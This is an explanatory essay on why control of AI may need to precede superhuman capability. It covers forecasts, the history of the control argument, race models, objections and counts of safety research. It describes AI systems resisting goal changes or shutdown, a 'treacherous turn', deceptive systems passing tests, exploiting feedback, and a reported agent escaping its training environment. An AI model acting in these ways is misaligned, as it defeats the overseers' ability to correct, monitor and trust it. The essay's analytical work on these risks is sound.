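# Building superhuman AI before it can be controlled, and the dispute over how far off it is

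## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody yet knows how to keep such a system reliably under human control. If the companies succeed before anyone learns how, people could lose the ability to direct or stop the system, possibly permanently. Many AI researchers hold some version of this view. People who disagree often reply that human-level AI is decades away, so there is time to solve the problem.

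In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing "superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Because the letter is so short, a signature shows that the signer is worried but not which steps of the argument they accept, and those steps differ a good deal in how anyone could check them.

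### Five premises

1. Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people.
2. They may succeed within a period that matters for planning.
3. No known method reliably controls such systems.
4. Safety work is not on course to supply a method first.
5. Failure could be severe and hard to reverse.

The companies' aims are the easiest part of the claim to check, because the companies state them in public and spend accordingly. Timing is much harder to check, and the evidence on it consists of surveys of researchers, the track record of earlier forecasts, measured trends in what AI systems can do, the history of other technologies, and arguments about what present methods lack. The length of "a period that matters for planning" depends on how long the safety work would take. If a reliable method of control needed thirty years of research, a system arriving in 2050 would come too soon.

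Evidence on whether a method of control exists comes from theory, laboratory experiments and real incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, concluded that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, or explain why the systems produce particular outputs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. The admission carries some weight because it goes against OpenAI's commercial interest, although Pachocki also wants mandatory safety standards, which would bind OpenAI's rivals too.

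Whether safety work will catch up depends on how fast it advances compared with capability work, and people usually judge this by counting the people, papers or money on each side. Pachocki doubts that progress in alignment will sufficiently outpace progress in general ability. But the same essay contains a reason to distrust these counts: some of the main safety advances came out of capability work. One example is training on human feedback, which made early AI assistants usable. Another is reading a model's written-out reasoning for signs of bad intent, which became possible only once companies had built models that reason in writing. OpenAI also hopes AI systems will do much of the alignment research, and if that works, the number of human safety researchers will matter less.

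There is no direct evidence of how severe a loss of control would be, because it has never happened. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about the odds. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

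The conclusion requires every premise to be true, so its probability is found by multiplying theirs. As an invented example, suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI surpassing people arrives within twenty years, a 50% chance that no reliable method of control exists by then, and a 40% chance that the result, in that case, is severe and permanent. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or a 10% chance of disaster, even though this person thinks no step is more likely than not.

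"It is decades away" is a reply about timing only. It does not contradict the claims that companies are trying to build superhuman AI, that no method for controlling it exists today and that failure would be bad. A longer wait would give safety researchers more years to catch up, but capability researchers would get the same years, so anyone who makes this reply also needs a reason to think the gap would narrow.

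### Terms for safety and control

*Capability* means what an AI system can do, regardless of what its makers want. *Alignment* means getting a system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A system can be powerful and still pursue the wrong thing, or be aligned but too weak to matter.

Pachocki further divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the system tries to accomplish the task it is given. Value alignment is whether it acts on sound principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unlike anything in its training. A company can test goal alignment on ordinary tasks, but it can observe value alignment mainly in cases that nobody thought to test.

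The *control problem* is the question of how people can keep directing, correcting or stopping a system more capable than they are. Alignment is one part of it. Other parts are monitoring, limits on what a system can reach, and a working means of shutdown. These matter most if alignment fails. *AI safety research* is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. This definition is loose, so counts of such research vary widely. The *safety gap* is the distance between what AI systems can do and what people know about controlling systems that capable.

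### Terms for the level of AI

*Human-level AI* is a general phrase for AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The phrase is too vague to base forecasts on, so Grace and colleagues gave their respondents two stricter definitions.

*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost. *Full automation of labor* exists when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything but cost more than the people it replaced would meet neither definition. The researchers' middle estimates for the two milestones are almost seventy years apart, even though the milestones look nearly identical because jobs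 consist of tasks.

Both definitions also concern what is feasible, not what businesses have adopted. The survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues mostly use it for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They also list definitions that require a system to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, to automate nearly all of AI research, or to form and pursue complex goals without people specifying how. HLMI also has an older, weaker sense, in which a machine need only do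 most jobs as well as a typical person.

A system can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, has a four-part definition of AGI that includes general robotic ability but does not require carrying out long projects. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a model could satisfy this definition and still be unable to do most remote office jobs. A machine that met all four conditions but could not keep track of any project lasting more than a week would count as AGI on Metaculus. It would not be HLMI, because human workers would still do many tasks better, and it would probably fall short of RAND's working definition as well.

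*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work. By these definitions it could arrive before HLMI, though forecasters often treat it as a later stage. HLMI also covers physical tasks, such as wiring a house. A system could therefore be superintelligent while electricians were still cheaper than robots, in which case HLMI would not have arrived. That is the case to worry about for the control problem. Pachocki similarly says that AI could become very dangerous without matching every human ability, if it matched enough of them.

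According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on September 29 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". US federal agencies may therefore now use "Super Intelligence" for any AI system, including an ordinary chatbot.

### How to read a timeline

A *timeline* is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. It is most useful when it assigns probabilities across a range of years, because a single date leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

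Grace and colleagues' combined forecast, from October 2023, gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast averages many people's answers, but one person could hold the same view without contradiction. Out of 100 equally likely futures, that person would expect HLMI to become feasible by the end of 2027 in 10, between 2028 and 2047 in another 40, and later or never in the remaining 50.

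Now compare this person, A, with a second person, B. Apart from A's figures for 2027 and 2047, the numbers are made up.

| HLMI feasible by the end of | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | under 1% |
| 2037 | 32% | 10% |
| 2047 | 50% | 50% |

If asked for a date, both would say that HLMI is about two decades away. That answer doesn't show that their near-term estimates differ by a factor of more than ten.

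"Decades away" usually refers only to the middle of the range of possible dates, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The middle can be especially misleading for AI because the range is lopsided. Arrival could be centuries away but can't be in the past, and the distant dates push the middle later without ruling out the early ones. The same survey's forecast for full automation of labor is an extreme case. It gives a 50% chance by 2116, ninety years from now, and a 10% chance by 2037, eleven years from now.

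Some people who say "decades away" are making the stronger claim that the chance of early arrival is close to zero. That position is coherent, and B roughly holds it. But it needs evidence against early arrival in particular, and a late middle estimate is not such evidence.

When an early date passes without HLMI, the chance of HLMI by a later date may fall only a little. Suppose 2027 ends without HLMI and A learns nothing else. Ten of A's 100 futures drop out, and HLMI arrives by 2047 in 40 of the remaining 90, so A's estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls from 50% to about 44%. This wouldn't show that A was wrong to say 10% for 2027, since things with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

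Forecasts can also refer to different stages of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The first stage matters most for control, because a system can cause harm inside a laboratory, or escape from one, before anyone sells it.

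### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, programs that carry out many-step work on a computer with little supervision, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that in November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, infers that intelligence is no longer what holds AI back. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that he sees the remaining gaps as know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. He may be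 generalizing too quickly from mathematics. Pachocki notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to score, and proofs are unusually easy to check. Robotics also lags, so HLMI has not arrived.

The leading companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher, and that its leaders believe AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff by March 2028. Meta's AI division is called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta's chief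 executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence, according to Mion (2026), in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. These statements are good evidence of what the companies intend but much weaker evidence of when it will happen, since executives have investors to impress. Executives also disagree with each other. At the summit where Altman spoke, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind questioned whether current designs can reach AGI at all.

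Some of the same executives now voice the worry about control themselves. According to ETV Bharat, Wang warned in November that people would find it nearly impossible to control an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may get, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. But they did not say what the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it.

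## The argument that control must come before superhuman ability

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before each increase in ability. The argument for putting safeguards first dates from the 1950s, and later writers spent about seventy years filling its gaps.

### How the argument developed

Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture for BBC radio, considered what would happen if machines came to think more intelligently than people. He supposed that people might keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He was gloomier in another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually take control, according to a timeline in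 Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing did not explain in either passage why the power switch might stop working.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people may not learn in time that they should stop a machine, even if they have the power to. He pointed out that a machine can get beyond human control without being more intelligent than people if it acts faster than they can understand what it is doing. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could stop the machines at any time but goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people can't step in effectively once a machine has started, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really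 desire". He also wrote that human understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance, which is the core of the argument that control must come first.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, added self-improvement to the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not argue for delay, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

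Later writers often drop that condition. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it in 1993, but Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both end the quotation just before it. The condition deserves more attention because Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it. They would have to trust its answer, so they would need some control over the machine before they asked. OpenAI's hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research has the same problem.

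In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why a machine with the wrong purpose might also resist correction. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument famous. He said in the interview *Letter from Utopia* that one aim of the book was to break the control problem into smaller problems that researchers could work on. An unnamed Oxford colleague told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence was "a second half of the 21st century problem", which addresses only the timing.

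Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, traced the control problem in *Human Compatible* (2019) to the standard practice of giving machines a fixed objective. He proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those are. Suppose such a machine is considering a plan with a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or +2 on average. Letting the user approve or block the plan is worth 0.6 × 10, or +6, because the user blocks it whenever it is bad. The machine therefore does better if it doesn't disable its off switch. This advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain that it knows best, and it shrinks if the user judges badly. Russell's proposal is still a research direction, and companies don't build today's leading models this way.

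Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the argument to modern AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems through training and nobody writes the goals in, so the systems may end up with goals their trainers did not intend. They stress most that a method of control must work on the first system able to defeat it, although it can be tested beforehand only on systems that cannot. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence.

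### The steps of the argument

People find it hard to specify what they want, and hard to get a machine to adopt it even when they can. Bengio and colleagues distinguish these two problems. In *goal misspecification*, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, such as answers that evaluators find convincing, whether or not they are correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. One game-playing agent learned to go to the place where a coin had always been, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Better instructions might fix misspecification but would not have helped that agent.

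A system with the wrong goal may have a reason to resist correction. Bostrom's argument for this combines two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system won't automatically have good goals. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that the same intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. For example, a system is more likely to achieve a goal if it continues to exist and to have that goal.

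Wiener's bottle factory can illustrate this. Suppose a capable AI system runs the factory, and its final goal is to make as many bottles as possible. The owner wants to change that goal to making a profit. The change would result in fewer bottles, so preventing it would serve the system's current goal, even if the system had no fear of death or hostility to the owner.

People who repeat Bostrom's reasoning often leave out its limits. It applies to goals that extend some way into the future, so a system that finishes a short task and stops has little reason to protect itself. He also lists cases in which an agent would change its own final goals, for example to make a promise that others can believe. The reasoning establishes a pressure toward resistance, but not how strong that pressure will be in any particular system.

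More capable systems are also harder to check. They do more per hour than people can review, and they may use methods that their reviewers don't understand. Bostrom adds a possibility he calls a *treacherous turn*, in which a system cooperates while it is weak, because resistance would fail, and strikes once it is strong enough to win. Its good behaviour in early tests would then be very weak evidence of how it would act later.

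Finally, people may not be able to recover from a first failure. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom says people might be unable to switch a system off because they have come to depend on it, as they have on the internet, or because the system anticipates the attempt. He notes that chimpanzees had good reasons to stop humans, but humans could foresee threats and plan around them.

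This last step makes the order matter. Without it, the other steps describe serious but ordinary faults that engineers could repair as they appeared.

### The intelligence explosion and the time for repair

The philosopher Chalmers restates Good's intelligence explosion as a series of premises. The first is that AI at least as intelligent as an average person will exist. The second is that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

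The weak point is how much each improvement contributes to the next. Bostrom's 2014 book offers an equation for this, dI/dt = O/R. Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the design effort going into improving it, and R is how hard further improvement is. Wilks, who taught AI for decades, calls the equation decorative, and nobody can in fact measure these quantities. But it does help to sort the possibilities. Suppose AI does the design work, so that O rises in proportion to I:

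- If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If R rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel out and progress is merely steady.
- If R rises faster than that, progress slows down even though the designers keep getting better.

Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong, because an explosion follows only if improvement gets little or no harder as ability rises.

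Yudkowsky describes a similar range of outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each equal gain in performance needs exponentially more computing, and self-improvement soon peters out. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth, perhaps until the economy doubles within a year or even a month, and people still have some chance to react. In an "intelligence explosion", a system improves its own software, or gets access to far more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

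Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how much the time to respond can depend on delays. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago reached a multiplication factor of 1.0006, meaning that 1,000 neutrons led on average to 1,000.6 in the next round. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the same factor had applied to the prompt neutrons alone, which emerge immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI behaves like uranium, but the example shows that a small change in the source of growth can cut the time to respond by a factor of more than a thousand. Experiments, chip manufacture and the need for human decisions slow AI research, and automation could remove some of these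 delays.

Chalmers' numbers for a separate "speed explosion" illustrate how accelerating progress would leave less time for repairs. Suppose AI systems design computer chips, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series would fit into four years, although physical limits would cut it short. Now suppose people need one year to find and fix a flaw in a method of control. During the first doubling, they have time to spare. If they start at the end of year three, all the remaining doublings will be over by the time they finish.

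The control-first argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and Wiener made it without assuming one. A slow rise in ability could still end with a system that people cannot correct. An explosion would remove most of the time for learning from mistakes along the way.

### A race between two dates

The danger is that AI systems will go beyond existing methods of control before adequate methods become available.

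The simplest model treats each as a random waiting time with a constant chance of ending in any given year (an exponential distribution) and assumes that the two are independent. If T_C has a mean of 10 years, its chance in a given short period is proportional to 1/10. If T_S has a mean of 20 years, its chance is proportional to 1/20. When one of them arrives, the chance that it is T_C is its share of the total:

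P(T_C before T_S) = mean(T_S) / (mean(T_C) + mean(T_S))

With means of 10 and 20 years, this comes to 20/30, or 2/3. The table gives two more cases. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either mean. Research usually has to build on earlier results, so the last column splits each wait into four successive stages of equal average length, keeping the total mean the same.

| Mean of T_C | Mean of T_S | Chance capability comes first | Same, with four stages |
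|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 years | 2/3 | 83% |
| 40 years | 20 years | 1/3 | 17% |
| 10 years | 10 years | 1/2 | 50% |

Moving the average date for capability from 10 years away to 40 greatly lowers the chance that it arrives before safety. But that chance is still not close to zero, even though safety then takes half as long on average, because the possible dates are widely spread. An exponential wait with a mean of 40 years has a 22% chance of ending within ten. The four-stage version has less spread, so the average lead matters more. Someone who replies that human-level AI is decades away therefore needs to be fairly sure of the date.

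The model's biggest fault is that it assumes T_C and T_S are independent. Safety researchers learn from capable systems, so progress toward T_C can also bring T_S closer. In an extreme version, useful work on control can begin only once some precursor system exists. If capability then needs another 5 years on average and safety another 10, the chance that capability comes first is 10/15, or 2/3. That chance is the same whether the precursor arrives next year or in 2060, because the years before it contribute nothing to control.

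AI may also automate both kinds of research. If it speeds them up equally, both mean times shrink by the same factor and the chance that capability comes first doesn't change. But suppose both means start at 10 years, and automation makes capability research four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast. The means become 2.5 and 5 years, and the chance that capability comes first rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Pachocki's point that training improves easily measured abilities fastest is a reason to expect such an imbalance. Companies could counteract it by assigning more of their AI systems to safety.

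A company that knows its control methods are inadequate can also postpone T_C, which the model treats as beyond anyone's influence. But the company must first recognise that T_S has not yet arrived, and a method may look adequate until a stronger system defeats it. The formula gives only the chance that capability comes first, which is higher than the chance of disaster because a system that existing methods cannot control might still do no harm.

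### Building first and fixing afterwards

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and shared the 2018 Turing Award, rejects the idea that control must come first. He argues that engineers make technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and improving the design. In 2024 he compared demands to work out how to control AI much smarter than people to a demand in 1925 to make transoceanic passenger jets safe, which nobody could have done before the jet engine existed. Aircraft became safe through decades of refinement, and he expects AI to do the same.

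Wiener had answered an early form of this objection in 1960. He considered a machine that learns to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably leave humanity "already wiped out". Its designers would have to train it on war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a course that scored as a victory but destroyed the country.

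Building a technology first and fixing it later works when people notice the failure, survive it and can still make the repair. Aircraft meet those conditions, and a crashed aircraft does not hide the cause from investigators or interfere with the redesign. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Fermi's reactor, where the uranium bricks did not push the control rod back out. He adds that Fermi already understood neutrons well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, but that nobody knows as much about how AI systems improve.

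LeCun's approach fits the systems of 2026. When OpenAI's agent escaped in September, for example, the company found the failure and paused to deal with it. His defenders can also argue that if ability rises gradually, so will the severity of failures, and people will get serious but survivable warnings before any fatal one. I find no flaw in that reasoning for visible failures.

It is much weaker if a system hides the fault until it is strong enough to resist repair, or if its ability grows so fast that the disaster comes only weeks after the warning.

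### Studying control before the systems exist

LeCun's comparison with jets raises a separate objection, that nobody can design controls for a machine whose workings are unknown. Bostrom partly agrees. He says in his talk that some parts of a solution may have to wait until people know the system's architecture, but that each part they solve in advance improves the odds of a good outcome.

The history gives both views some support. Much of the early discussion was about how programmers could write human values into code, which is not how today's models acquire them. Wilks complained in 2019 that Bostrom assumed an AI built around logical inference and explicit goals, and paid little attention to machine learning. But Wiener's point about speed and Bostrom's point about self-preservation do not depend on the AI's design, and researchers still use both.

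This objection is also hard to reconcile with the reply that there is time because AI is decades away. If researchers can do nothing useful until the right systems exist, which is the precursor case in the race model, they can't use the decades before then to solve the problem.

The objection has also become weaker since 2014, because researchers now have capable systems to study. It would regain some strength if Hassabis's doubts about current designs proved right and a different design led to superintelligence. Researchers might then have to redo part of their work, with less time left.

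### Good behaviour so far

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that existing evidence suggests AI can be controlled without great difficulty. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which no parent or employer can do with a human brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly toward the behaviour developers reward. Human values also appear throughout the training data, so models learn them early. Belrose and Pope see this as the reason today's systems are mostly helpful and mostly do as people ask.

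In Bostrom's talk, an AI system told to make people smile sticks electrodes into their faces. He called the example a cartoon, but it made it seem likely that AI would misunderstand human wishes. Current chatbots understand that nobody would mean that by the request, which is good evidence against this old fear. Bostrom himself hoped that AI would learn what people value instead of following a written list.

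But a system that understands what people want may not act on it. Developers can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers do. Training also rewards what evaluators can see. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive. Helpfulness on everyday tasks is a poor test of what Pachocki calls value alignment.

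Good behaviour is some evidence that a system is not deceptive, provided that deceptive systems sometimes slip up. Defenders of the control-first argument sometimes wrongly dismiss this evidence entirely, on the grounds that a deceptive system would behave well too. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be sound or deceptive, and that a sound system always passes a set of tests while a deceptive one passes half the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is deceptive falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If deceptive systems pass 95% of the time, it falls only to about 49%. Belrose and Pope's evidence therefore counts for a good deal when systems are poor at concealment, and for less as they get better at it.

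### Systems without goals of their own

Wilks asks why a superintelligent machine would have fixed or hostile goals, and says Bostrom never explains where such goals would come from. He argues that people change their goals as circumstances change, and that a species with rigid goals would die out. A machine might even revere the humans who made it, as many religious people revere a creator.

Bostrom's argument requires only that an AI's goals differ from people's, so the complaint about hostility misses it. His 2012 paper contains an answer to the complaint about fixity. An intelligent system would constantly change its intermediate goals, but it would usually have a reason to keep its final ones, because it would judge any change by its current goals. The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that reveres humans, but someone would have to know how to produce that reverence.

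Wilks is more convincing when he doubts that AI must be organised around goals. A system that predicts text or answers questions may pursue nothing beyond the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers are trying to separate the ability to predict from the tendency to act and hope to use the resulting systems to monitor less trustworthy ones. If such systems could do most of what people want from superintelligence, Bostrom's reasons why an AI would try to preserve itself would mostly not apply.

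Companies are building agents because customers pay for systems that carry out long projects, get around obstacles and need little supervision. Such systems need something that works like a goal for the length of the project. A company can also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Superintelligence without lasting goals may well be possible, but someone would have to choose to build it and persuade competitors to do the same.

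## How much research goes into safety compared with capability

Nobody can measure how long capability and safety research will each take, so people who argue that safety is falling behind compare the papers, staff, money and computing power devoted to each. Safety gets a small share by all four measures, but how small depends heavily on what people count as safety research.

### Papers

In 2026 researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety. Between 2019 and 2026, the yearly number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999 and their share of all papers from 0.3% to 8.3%, even though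 NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide, arrived at a much lower share. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research.

The two figures are compatible. ETO's data stop at 2023, and safety's share of conference papers grew especially fast between 2023 and 2024. ETO also compares safety with all AI research, including papers that apply existing methods to medical scans or crop yields, where the question of controlling AI seldom comes up. These differences in dates and venues must more than offset the difference in definitions, which should have given ETO the higher share. ETO tried to capture everything that people commonly link to AI safety or security, while the conference classifier put fairness and truthfulness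 in separate classes.

ETO calls its numbers estimates, and they have changed between versions. About 30% of the 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. ETO's newer table gives only 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024. The count should have risen, because the newer period replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's data or counting method must have changed.

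Most of the conference papers have little to do with controlling systems more capable than people. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is the largest category, with 657 papers. The categories closest to the control problem are much smaller:

- scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check): 164
- monitoring: 53
- scheming and deception: 34
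- control (limiting the damage a misaligned system could do): 9

These add up to 260 papers in eight years, or about one in every 215 the conferences accepted. This count is harsh because it excludes interpretability, which may turn out to be essential for control. It also leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where researchers publish much of their work on control.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to estimate safety's share of each company's research from the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and clearly falling at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. The author suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams started to publish more.

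That explanation fits the other count, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety. The count includes only research relevant to extreme risks. Anthropic published 11 such papers in 2024 and 20 in 2025, so its safety research was growing even as safety research fell as a share of its output. The nine companies together published 40 in 2024, 41 in 2025, and 24 in the first five months of 2026. The institute's staff took over the counting from an independent researcher in mid-2025, so the figures before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

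### People

According to the most detailed headcount, from 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. A 2022 count by the same person found 300 and 100, respectively.

The 2025 estimate lists 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations. The headcount for each was an intuitive guess, made after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Readers soon found that one organisation was listed twice, and one reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed.

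The growth rate is less certain than the total. The person who made the count fitted a curve to the technical figures and got growth of 21% a year, but assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. The data for 2010, the year Google DeepMind began, therefore include the 30 safety researchers it had in 2025. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look too slow. An increase from 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025 is growth of 26% a year, but part of that increase comes from organisations that the earlier count missed.

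A list of organisations also leaves out people who work on safety elsewhere, such as university researchers and company engineers who do it part of the time. The conference data give an idea of how many there are. Researchers on that project found links to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders for only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that they could check. They think they missed about a tenth of the links, but even allowing for that, most people who write safety papers work outside the dedicated field. The figure of 1,100 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many people have AI safety as their job at a safety organisation, but a serious undercount of how many do safety research. Some people in 2026 speak of a few thousand working on AI risk, but there is no comparable list to support that figure.

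There is no matching count of capability researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or nearly 80% a year, but many of those employees sell or maintain products, and some work on safety.

The companies could settle much of this question by publishing their own numbers. The Future of Life Institute asked them how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a figure. It reported "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers.

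### Money

Charitable funding is the easiest spending to count because many funders publish their grants. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August.

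Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because funders give to each other, and the 2026 total is partly a forecast. The forecast assumes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. By November 1, the foundation had not published a list of the grants it described in June.

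Funding estimates depend on definitions as much as paper counts do. Manifund credits Coefficient Giving with $409 million for 2025, $58 million more than Coefficient's own figure, because it includes a second fund for global catastrophic risks. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) counts only "strict" AI safety and puts the whole field at $220 million for the same year, well under half of Manifund's total for the field.

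Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so even $1.85 billion in charitable funding for safety is less than 1% of that. But this comparison understates safety's share of research spending. Most of the companies' money buys chips and data centres, many of which serve customers rather than research. The charitable total also leaves out government programmes and companies' own safety teams.

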